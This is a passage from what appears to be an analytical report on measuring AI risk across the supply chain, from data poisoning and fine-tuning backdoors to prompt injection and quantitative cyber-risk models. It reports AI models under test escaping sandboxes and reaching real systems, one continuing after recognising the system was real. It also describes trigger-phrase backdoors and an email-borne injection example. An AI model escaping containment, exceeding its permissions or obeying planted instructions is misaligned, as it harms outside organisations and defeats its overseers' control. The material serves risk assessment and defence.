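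Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It contrasts them with OpenAI's case, in which the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. The distinction is useful for measurement because the two problems need different tests. A tester can catch an open connection by checking every route to the internet before a run, but somebody has to attack the environment itself to find out whether a model can escape when it is correctly configured. The operational failure doesn't fully excuse the models, because Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic's account is detailed and first-hand, but the company was searching its own records and has an interest in the milder interpretation. It said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR,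 an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Hosting and distribution

Developers download models and software packages from public hubs, often because they recognize the name. Criminals exploit this by uploading a malicious file under a trusted name or by taking over a genuine package. The file runs on the developer's computer and can steal passwords or give the criminals access to other systems.

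Plexal and GCSCC describe two such cases. In 2022 attackers uploaded a package that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, and stole data from people who installed it. In 2025 somebody compromised a popular package for managing logins and republished it with malicious files. Popularity is not much of a safeguard. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a trending repository that used OpenAI's name and that researchers reasonably took to be genuine. The article suggests that hubs stop unaffiliated accounts from publishing under the names of well-known organisations.

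A hub can measure how many people install a malicious file before it is removed. The package that Mythos 5 published, for example, ran on 15 real systems in roughly an hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it. At least one of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them, so installation counts can overstate how many people an attack fooled. The package still harmed that company by stealing its credentials.

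These checks look for malicious code, so they would not find a backdoor in a model's weights, which contain no code. The uploader may not know about the backdoor either. The hubs hold the download records but can't see what happens afterwards, and downloaders may not know what they are running. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample was small, and all the respondents were about to attend a workshop on the subject. There is good evidence that these attacks happen, but these cases don't show what share of downloads they affect.

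### Modification

A safety test applies to one set of weights running with particular instructions and tools. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and experiments that Williams and colleagues collected show that this can weaken safeguards as well as improve abilities. The original developer's tests may therefore understate what the modified model can do and overstate how often it refuses.

Modifiers may remove safeguards on purpose or damage them by accident. They can also be victims, if an outside contractor tampers with their data. Souly and colleagues tested this kind of tampering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They added examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests when these were followed by a trigger phrase. As in the training experiments, the number of poisoned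 examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the modified Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their general abilities stayed about the same.

Repeating the safety tests after each modification should catch much accidental damage, but a modifier who doesn't know the trigger would see the model pass. The tests are still worth running, and their most useful result is the difference between the original and modified versions. The modifier gives both versions the same harmful requests and ability tests, under the same conditions, and records how much the refusal rate and scores have changed.

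The modifier is the only party sure to have both the original and the modified model, but it may not have good tests for dangerous abilities. If it worked from downloaded weights, the original developer may never learn that the new version exists. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what can happen to safeguards, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary business. The ransomware record lists trained refusals as a control that the developer runs. If the agent company fine-tunes the model, that entry needs a new test result, and the agent company has to take responsibility for it.

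### Integration with tools

A model that only writes text needs a person to act on what it writes. Once an integrator connects it to email, a database or a payment system, it can act by itself, and the same mistake does more harm. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers supplied. The affected accounts included those of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the Obama White House. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its collection. To cause this harm, the assistant needed only permission to change account details based on a conversation, not any advanced ability.

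The hackers typed their requests to the assistant directly, but prompt injection can work without direct contact. Suppose the agent company's product reads a customer's inbox and can send messages. An attacker emails the customer an instruction to forward last month's invoices. The model receives the email as text alongside the customer's genuine request and may follow the instruction, even if the customer never opens the email.

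Integrators can plant such instructions themselves and count how often they succeed. A low success rate is not very reassuring, because it depends on which attacks the testers think of, and real attackers can keep trying new ones after release. Integrators can more easily list what the model could do if an instruction succeeded: which records it can read, whom it can contact, and which actions it can take without a person's approval. This list requires no probabilities, and it gives an upper limit on the direct damage as long as the permissions hold.

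Most of the evidence about actual attacks is in the integrator's logs, which record what the model read and which tools it used. The developer may see the requests that pass through its servers, but usually not what happened in the customer's systems afterwards. The Instagram case proves that the threat is real, but analysts can't use it to estimate how often such attacks succeed elsewhere, because nobody has reported how many attempts failed.

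### Deployment and use

Many of the people harmed by AI systems never chose to use them. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues include both cases. A deployer that counted only complaints from its users would miss the workers and the news outlets, so it should also estimate how many people its system affects.

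A controlled test is a much better way to measure errors than a collection of incident reports. One entry in the same collection is in fact such a test. In 2020, researchers ran 19.8 hours of recorded speech through five commercial speech recognition systems, which on average got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers could calculate a rate for each group because they knew how many words there were and who had spoken them. A hospital could do the same with a sample of its own consultations before relying on automatic notes.

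Misuse is harder to measure because the people responsible hide it. The company that runs the accounts can count the harmful requests it detects per million and the accounts it closes. If these numbers double, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have improved its detection. To tell which, it could plant a known number of harmful requests and check how many its monitors catch. In the ransomware example, the agent company would have to run this check, since the developer sees only the requests that the agent product passes on.

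Even the total amount of AI use is uncertain. Sheh and Geappen point out that employees may summarise work emails with AI without their employer's knowledge. They also imagine a doctor filling in patient records on a medical tablet without noticing that an update has added an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard.

### The study of 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues provide the most detailed public data on which companies are behind AI incidents. They wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 then read every record and identified who had deployed the system, who had provided it and, where relevant, who had supplied the component that failed. On a sample of 100 incidents its labels agreed closely with a human coder's,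 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the researchers kept the 1,901 for which a company had filed reports both before and after the event. Neither criterion relates to safety. Leaving aside seven of the 1,901 incidents, 1,107 arose in the AI system's own outputs or behaviour, 472 in the way people used or encountered it, and 315 in wider effects on markets, institutions or society.

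Misuse and malicious actors account for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901 left after filtering. The filter removed 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents because their records name no company that provided or deployed the system. These removals also raised the share of incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems from 13% to 30%, so the filtered incidents are not evidence that faulty systems cause most AI harm.

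Companies had already told investors about the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products instead. These percentages don't show whether deployers cause more harm than providers, because nobody knows how many systems each group runs.

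Who holds which position also depends partly on definitions. The AI Incident Database, one of the three sources, lists the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers alongside Meta, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta. They also treat a developer that tests its own model before release as the deployer, so the breach of Hugging Face counts as a deployment incident, and anyone looking for testing failures would have to search for them separately. Agreement between the two AI models that coded the incidents was lower for deployers (0.66 to 0.84) than for providers (0.86 to 0.92).

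The incident data depends heavily on what journalists notice, because companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Media coverage favours large, English-speaking firms, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the sample. The sample excludes OpenAI because it isn't registered with the SEC, although the researchers link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

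Dates are unreliable too. Where the databases give both the date of the record and the date the harm began, the record is dated a median of 117 days later. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one of the three databases, is dated 1 September, although the breaches occurred between April and July. An analyst who relied on that date could wrongly blame safeguards that Anthropic introduced in August. The researchers used the date the harm began for the 1,036 of 1,901 incidents where they could find it.

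AI incident data can suggest scenarios for the ransomware record, but it can't be used to estimate a rate. A small firm whose files are locked will rarely know whether the criminals used an AI model, let alone which one, so its case may never enter an AI incident database.

### The stages side by side

| Stage | What can be harmed, and by whom | Main pathway | Quantity to measure | Who holds the data | Quality of the evidence |
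|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The model's behaviour, by anyone who can place text in a dataset | Planted documents teach a hidden behaviour | Poisoned documents that get through the filters | Website hosts, developer | Good experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, but no known frequency |
| Training and storage of weights | The weights, by intelligence agencies, criminals or insiders | A break-in, or abuse of authorised access | People and machines with access; success rate of hired attackers | Developer, cloud company | Poor: expert judgement and few public cases |
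| Testing | Organisations outside the test, with no harm intended | The model under test reaches real systems | Runs that reach outside systems; time to detection | Developer, testing partner | Detailed, but few cases and mostly the companies' own accounts |
| Hosting and distribution | Downloaders' computers and passwords, by criminals | A malicious file under a trusted name | Installations before removal | Model hubs, package registries | Real cases, but no reliable rate |
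| Modification | The original safeguards, by careless or hostile modifiers | Fine-tuning weakens refusals or adds abilities | Change in refusal rate and ability scores | Modifier | Good experiments, but little on ordinary practice |
| Integration with tools | Data and accounts within the system's reach, by outsiders | Hostile instructions lead to harmful actions | Success rate of planted instructions; list of permissions | Integrator | Real cases, but test results depend on the attacks tried |
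| Deployment | People the system affects, including non-users, often with no attacker | An error leads to a wrong decision or an injury | Error rate for each group; number of people affected | Deployer | Good where somebody has run a controlled test, otherwise mostly press reports |
| Use | Victims of fraud and attacks, by users with harmful aims | The system helps with a harmful request | Harmful requests per million; share that monitors catch | The company that runs the accounts | Poor, because the count depends on detection |

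## Estimating risk in numbers

Counts of harmful requests or stolen passwords do not tell a company how much harm to expect. For that, an analyst has to follow the pathway to its end and multiply:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Expected harm is the average loss per year over many years in which conditions stay the same. Suppose that, without AI, criminal groups like the one in the ransomware record make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. If the groups make 15,000 attempts a year with the agent product and 8% succeed, at the same cost per success, the expected harm rises to $240 million a year. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

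| What AI changes | Calculation | Expected harm per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 10,000 × 5% × $200,000 | $100m | |
| Number of attempts only | 15,000 × 5% × $200,000 | $150m | $50m |
| Chance of success only | 10,000 × 8% × $200,000 | $160m | $60m |
| Both | 15,000 × 8% × $200,000 | $240m | $140m |

The two separate increases add up to $110 million, but the total increase is $140 million. The other $30 million comes from their interaction, because the 5,000 extra attempts also succeed more often. If the agent company closed enough accounts to bring attempts back to 10,000, it would prevent $80 million of harm rather than $50 million, because it would also remove the $30 million interaction. If it brought the success rate back to 5% instead, it would prevent $90 million. The two reductions can't be added together, because both include the same $30 million.

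### Steps and routes

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step works, so analysts write the probability of success as a product. For the ransomware group:

P(success) = P(enter) × P(spread, given entry) × P(lock files, given spread)

If these probabilities are 25%, 50% and 40%, the product is 5%. If AI raises the chance of entry to 32% and the chance of locking the files to 50%, the product becomes 8%. The product leaves out the demand for payment, because a victim that refuses to pay still has to repair its systems. Whether the victim pays affects the harm per success.

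The words "given entry" matter because firms that are easy to enter probably also have weak defences inside. The chance of criminals spreading through a network they have already entered may therefore be well above the chance for an average firm. An analyst who used the average firm's figure would underestimate the risk.

Sometimes either of two routes is enough. If one works with probability p and the other with probability q, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

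1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the group can try two routes into a firm, it fails only if both fail. Suppose that phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff) works 20% of the time and that a flaw in the firm's web server lets the group in 6.25% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the group's chance of entry is 1 − 0.80 × 0.9375, or 25%. But if every firm with the flaw would also have fallen for the phishing, the chance stays at 20%. Treating such linked routes as independent therefore overstates the risk. When an attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed, the same mistake understates it.

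### What an average hides

Suppose one kind of attack happens 500 times a year and costs $200,000 each time, while another has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion. Both have an expected harm of $100 million a year. The small attacks happen every year, so insurers can set a price for them. The large one will probably not happen for decades, but it could ruin the victims and their insurers when it does. Only the large attack would exceed the $1 billion threshold for a single incident in California's SB 53.

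A decision about release therefore needs at least one more number: the chance that losses in a year will reach some severe amount. For a threshold of $1 billion, that chance is 1% for the large attack and practically zero for the small ones, if they are separate events. But if the criminals found a flaw in software that most small firms use, they could succeed 5,000 times in one year and cause $1 billion of damage.

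The average harm per success can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 99% of successful attacks cost $100,000 and the other 1% cost $10.1 million. The average is still $200,000, and the rare attacks account for just over half of the total. An analyst who studied 50 successful attacks would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. In that case, they would estimate the average at $100,000, half its true value.

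### From a scenario to a distribution

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the most detailed procedure so far for producing such estimates. Most of the authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. The procedure has six steps:

1. The analyst chooses scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. Existing lists of these gave 560 combinations for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues kept a small set that was mostly common in the past, plausible, and likely to change with AI.
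2. The analyst breaks each scenario into parameters, which for an attack are the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the harm per success. Smaller parameters are easier to estimate, but any route that nobody lists drops out of the model.
3. The analyst estimates the baseline without AI from past frequencies and case studies, and an expert reviews it.
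4. The analyst chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a parameter. Murray and colleagues use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate what each parameter would be if criminals had an AI system with a given score. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and revise them.
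6. A computer combines the estimates into a distribution of expected harm.

To test the expert review in step 3, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot three deliberate errors.

The last step turns each expert's answer into a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as dollars, they use the PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the harm per success in the ransomware example were at least $50,000, most likely $150,000 and at most $550,000,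 the mean would be $200,000. An analyst who multiplied the most likely values would use $150,000 and underestimate the expected harm by a quarter.

The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these curves. One round might draw 12,000 attempts, a success rate of 4% and a harm of $250,000 per success, for a total of $120 million. After thousands of rounds, the results show which totals are common and which are rare. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together and disagreements between experts widen the final range.

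The random draws represent the experts' uncertainty about the averages but leave out the ordinary variation between good and bad years. If 5% of the rounds come out above $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that the average yearly loss is above $1 billion. The chance that next year's loss is above $1 billion could be higher or lower. The procedure therefore doesn't give the figure for severe losses that a release decision needs, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

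### Nine kinds of cyberattack

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the six steps to nine scenarios. (This is the ransomware study that Anterola and colleagues cite under Barrett's name.) The scenarios range from invoice diversion by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Two pairs of scenarios, one on ransomware against firms and one on sabotage of power utilities, each compare a small target with a large one to test whether AI helps attackers move up to larger targets. The scenarios within each pair are otherwise the same.

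The researchers compared three levels of AI assistance: no meaningful help, the best AI available in autumn 2025, and a future system that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Models have since improved a great deal, so the middle level is already out of date.

In the scenario for ransomware against small firms, the researchers assumed that before AI, 10 criminal groups each made 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and a cost of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. That happens to be close to the invented baseline above, but it comes from far fewer, more expensive attacks. An attack is unlikely to succeed even though no single step is unlikely, because the 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, each between 50% and 90%.

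The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and nine agreed. These nine covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

According to these estimates, the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's phishing attacks. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the fall came from the method. The baseline ranges were wide and sometimes lopsided, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the mean even if nobody expects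 AI to make attackers worse. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI was no help.

Depending on the scenario, the biggest factor in the increases was the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they did. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. Within the attacks, AI helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. There was little sign that it helped ransomware groups move from small firms to large ones.

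When factors multiply each other, Murray and colleagues divide the total increase between them in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. In the invented example, attempts rise by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 1.6. Their logarithms are in a ratio of about 46 to 54, so attempts would account for about $65 million of the $140 million increase and the chance of success for about $75 million. This method splits the $30 million interaction between the two factors, which makes scenarios easier to compare but hides that either of two safeguards could remove that interaction.

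The estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware against small firms with the AI available in autumn 2025, 90% of the simulated results lay between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold range. The number of criminal groups alone could be anywhere from about 4 to 58. Learning the true value of any one factor would not have narrowed the range much, because every factor contributed to it.

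Even this range probably understates the disagreement, because it comes from simulated experts. Their probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers ran the same scenario with the human experts' answers, AI increased the total risk by much more, in places over ten times as much, though nobody knows which group's estimates were more accurate.

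The estimates also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do, whatever safeguards its developer has added, and that defenders don't improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The figures therefore describe something close to inherent risk, and an analyst would have to multiply them by the chance that criminals get past the safeguards before comparing them with a limit on residual risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, and suggest using them to compare risks or see which way they are moving. That seems right for most of the scenarios, but for espionage and large-firm ransomware even the direction is doubtful.

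### Networks that learn, and broad bands

The calculations behind these nine scenarios use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Murray and colleagues use theirs mainly to multiply probabilities along a chain. Their network can't show, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

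*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues for networks that combine benchmark scores, deliberate attacks on the model, reports on real criminals and expert opinion, and that analysts update whenever new evidence arrives. It uses phishing as its case study. One way to combine expert opinion with new evidence is to treat the opinion as a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of ransomware attacks at 5% and is confident enough for the opinion to count as much as 100 observed attempts, 5 of them successful. If security firms then observe 50 real attempts, 7 of them successful, the new estimate is 12 in 150, or 8%. A less confident expert's opinion would count for fewer attempts, so the same data would change the estimate more.

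A network of this kind can also be used to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 attempts use AI and 8% of them succeed, while 5% of the other 500 succeed. That gives 40 successes with AI and 25 without it. If all we know is that an attempt succeeded, the probability that it used AI therefore rises from 50% to about 62%. The same reasoning can show which events would most likely have led to a breach of a threshold, and so which ones a company should monitor.

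A Bayesian network needs a large number of probabilities. A variable that depends on five others, each either true or false, needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations, and there may be no data for most of them. Somebody also has to keep revising both the arrows and the numbers, since criminals may find a route that the diagram doesn't contain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* acknowledges these problems and expects researchers to start with small networks for a few important thresholds. It is less convincing when it presents Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative that typically needs plenty of historical data, because Murray and colleagues ran their simulations on expert estimates and used the simulations to get results from a Bayesian network.

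Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask for much less precision. They adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could happen and estimate how likely it is. According to Murray and colleagues, analysts using the adapted version place each harm's severity and likelihood in broad bands, many spanning a factor of ten or more, and combine the two into one of ten risk levels. They calculate the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

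Bands suit a subject where experts disagree by a factor of ten. But if a band ran from $100 million to $1 billion a year, the ransomware example would stay inside it even though its expected harm more than doubled. If the baseline were $90 million instead, a small increase would move it up a level. The likelihood formula also suits a single catastrophe better than it suits ransomware, because it leaves out the number of attempts, and AI may do much of its damage by making attacks more frequent.

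| Approach | Inputs | Output | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step model | Past attacks, benchmark scores, experts' ranges | A distribution of average yearly harm for each scenario | Extreme losses, new kinds of attack, links between parameters |
| Network with regular updates | The same, plus deliberate attacks on the model and reports on real criminals | The probability of each risk level, and its likely causes | More probabilities than the data can support; no use without upkeep |
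| Broad bands | Judgements of severity and likelihood | One of ten risk levels | Changes within a band, results near an edge, repeated small attacks |

A company could combine the approaches by using bands to sort a long list of threats, building a six-step model for the few that matter most, and adding updates where evidence arrives often enough to justify the effort.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

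A figure such as $240 million looks like a measurement, even when it is a product of guesses. A manager may remember it and forget the range, particularly if the range is inconvenient. Rounding helps a little, and publishing the range next to the figure helps more. The main reply to this objection is that words are no safer. A company that says AI will "significantly" increase ransomware losses can claim to have been right whatever happens. If it predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, everyone can see that something was wrong with the model. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing it.

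Data is scarce because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims hide their losses. The figures also conflict. Murray and colleagues cite one security firm that put the average ransom payment at $2.73 million and another that put it at about $550,000. Two sources reported that around 30% of victims pay, while a third found that 56% had paid and got their data back. Part of this gap may exist because the third source apparently asked companies about their worst attack.

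Other fields estimate risk with little data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives the example of ship collisions, for which researchers have built network models largely from expert judgement because serious accidents are rare. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because attackers, unlike ships' crews, may study the model and change their behaviour to defeat it. A stronger argument for estimating is that a company that refuses to do so must still use the same poor data to decide whether to release its product. If it writes the estimate down, it can at least see which missing fact would be most worth finding out.

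Unknown pathways are a more serious problem, because a risk model can only include attacks that somebody thought of. All nine cyber scenarios involve a person or group who wants to attack, so none would have covered the breach of Hugging Face, where the attackers were AI models under test. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and argue that new kinds would probably make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That was a reasonable guess about crime in 2025, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model that people will use for years.

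Analysts can partly correct for this by adding a leak term, the probability that the attack succeeds by some route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If the ransomware baseline included a 1% leak, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or just under 6%, and the expected harm would rise from $100 million to $119 million. Nobody can measure the 1%, but zero is also a guess and almost certainly too low. A leak term covers only new routes to a known harm, so the estimate still leaves out harms that nobody has imagined.

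Finally, analysts often assume that their parameters are independent because there are too many dependencies to estimate. Experts estimated 10 parameters for ransomware attacks on small firms, which form 45 pairs. Asking the experts about every pair as well would raise the number of questions from 10 to 55 at each level of AI ability.

The assumption can make an estimate look far more certain than it is. Suppose that an analyst is 90% sure that each of the three numbers in the ransomware baseline lies between half and double its stated value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for expected harm runs from about $30 million to $330 million. If they all go in the same direction, perhaps because every source overlooks the same victims, the range runs from $12.5 million to $800 million. (Both ranges assume that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, in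 which doubling a value is as likely as halving it.)

Murray and colleagues include some of these links. Their experts estimate each step on the assumption that the one before it succeeded, and the same benchmark scores affect several parameters at once. But the model doesn't link the number of criminal groups to their chance of success, although more people would presumably take up ransomware if it worked more often. The scenarios can also share an error. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will all nine estimates. A simple precaution is to run the calculation twice, once with independent parameters and once with strongly linked ones, and publish both ranges. If both ranges lead to the same decision, the links between the 45 pairs don't affect it.

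### Checking estimates against events

Analysts can do some checks before they know whether a forecast was right. Murray and colleagues calculated that their ransomware baseline implied revenue of about $210,000 a year for each member of a criminal group, which seemed plausible, if a little low. They also scaled their figures up to the estimated total number of ransomware affiliates. This gave total ransom payments of about $600 million a year, fairly close to one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. A check like this can catch a tenfold error but not a twofold one.

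Agreement between two groups of experts is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may have read the same reports. The better test is to write down a forecast and later compare it with what happened. In the ransomware example, the agent company would record its estimates for the coming year, with ranges, before releasing the product. If its 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true value over many such forecasts, so a single miss is little evidence that the ranges are wrong.

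The company should check each parameter as well as the total, because errors can cancel out. Suppose it predicts 15,000 attempts, an 8% success rate and $200,000 per success, but the real figures are 24,000, 4% and $250,000. The total is $240 million in both cases, so checking only the total would miss the errors in all three parameters. A company that used this forecast to choose a safeguard would have worried too much about the success rate and too little about the number of attempts.

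Analysts can test a risk model on past incidents instead of waiting for new ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests giving the model only the information that was available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident. One of its examples is a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Hindsight can bias this test, because an analyst who knows how the campaign went can easily build a model that predicts it. The people who build the model should therefore not choose the incidents used to test it.

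Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These studies come closest to isolating the effect of AI because the researchers decide who gets to use it, but they can test only parameters that fit into an experiment, such as whether a novice can break into a practice network. No experiment can ethically measure how many more people would turn to crime, so the researchers would need data from security companies for that. Such data could also test a prediction from one of their models, that ransomware groups will carry out noticeably more attacks each once AI can solve all the tasks in one of the two benchmarks.

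If the number of attacks goes up, it will still be hard to say why. AI models improve every few months, but police operations, software flaws and the price of cryptocurrency also affect ransomware. Losses varied widely from year to year even before AI could have much effect. One survey that Murray and colleagues cite found that the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and a later edition found that it fell by half in another. In the invented example, AI raises expected harm by a factor of 2.4, and normal yearly variation could hide an effect of that size.

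The baseline is meant to solve this problem, but it is becoming harder to observe. Murray and colleagues took theirs mostly from data covering the previous two or three years, because they judged that few criminals were using AI effectively then. They note that in May 2024 a leading model could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in one of their benchmarks. An analyst starting today has no such period to use, because police and insurance records from 2026 include attacks both with and without AI, and it is rarely possible to tell from them which attacks used it.

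The obvious substitutes all have flaws. Figures from 2023 reflect the criminals, software and defences of that year. Comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't is misleading if the more skilled groups adopted it first. In an uplift study, the people without AI may have learned their skills from a chatbot the year before. For the ransomware record, the best option is probably to keep the old $100 million baseline with its date attached, correct it for changes that clearly have nothing to do with AI, and widen the range every year, since nobody can now observe a world without AI.

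## Turning evaluation scores into risk estimates

To estimate the harm from the ransomware group, an analyst needs to know how much the agent product raises the group's chance of entering a firm's network, spreading through it and locking the files. AI developers rarely measure that. Most of their tests measure how often a model solves hacking puzzles or finishes a simulated attack, with no criminals or real victims involved. The analyst therefore has to estimate the group's chance of success from those scores, which is probably the weakest step in the calculation.

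The quickest way to turn a score into a risk estimate is to treat the score as the probability. Anterola and colleagues do this for one of their attacker tiers, taking its success rate from the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. They acknowledge that the simulation does not directly estimate success in real crime.

The simulation gives every model the same way into the network, so the 60% success rate doesn't measure the chance of entry. If it replaces only the steps after entry in the invented ransomware example, the chance of success is the 32% chance of entry × 60%, or about 19%, and expected harm rises from $240 million a year to $576 million. If an analyst takes the score to cover every step, 60% replaces the original 8% and expected harm is $1.8 billion, about three times as much. Both estimates are probably too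 high, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

### From the decision to the test

A score is easier to interpret if the test was built for the decision at hand. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision, then choosing the threat model, then working out which abilities the attacker lacks, and finally designing a test. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack the power plants or other critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and already know the site, so testing the AI's programming ability or knowledge of the site would reveal little about the added risk. They may not know how to move from one machine to another without setting off alarms, so the official should test whether the AI can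 help them do that.

For the ransomware record, the steps could look like this:

| Step | Ransomware example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to offer paid accounts a new version of the agent product that can run code |
| Threat model | Five people who know the general methods of intrusion but little about any particular victim |
| Ability they lack | Finding and exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar firm's server |
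| Test | The agent gets access to server software it has not seen before and has to break in |
| Parameter | The chance of entry, which is 25% without AI |

A quiz on hacking methods would be cheaper, but it would measure what the group already knows.

Even a well-chosen test can measure the wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to find a flaw in some code and use it to obtain a hidden piece of text. The model may instead remember the solution from its training data or look it up online. Testers could turn off internet access, but real attackers have it. The version with internet access measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, while the version without it comes closer to measuring whether the model can discover new ones. Small firms are often slow to install updates, so the version with internet access is probably more useful for estimating the risk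 to them.

### Three criteria for an indicator

A company can't build a new test for every parameter, so it will usually have to rely on existing ones. Murray and colleagues set three criteria for using a test score as a key risk indicator. First, the test must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Otherwise it can't distinguish a dangerous new model from the one before. Second, the research community must have validated the test. Third, its tasks must be relevant to the parameter, which experts in the field should confirm.

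The second criterion is ambiguous. Murray and colleagues judge validation by how often other researchers cite a benchmark and whether it appears on influential leaderboards, while Anterola and colleagues look for independent replication. Replication is a better standard for release decisions, because a popular benchmark can still have faulty tasks, and a citation doesn't mean anyone has rerun the test.

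For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues also wanted realistic tasks, a fixed method of scoring and a way to rank tasks by difficulty. They considered 24 benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Most of the others consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the three criteria to a partly different list, which included these four tests:

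| Test | Content | Best result cited | Validation | Relevance to an attack on a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from hacking competitions | About 93%, so saturated | Several companies use it | Partial: separate puzzles, not a chain of steps |
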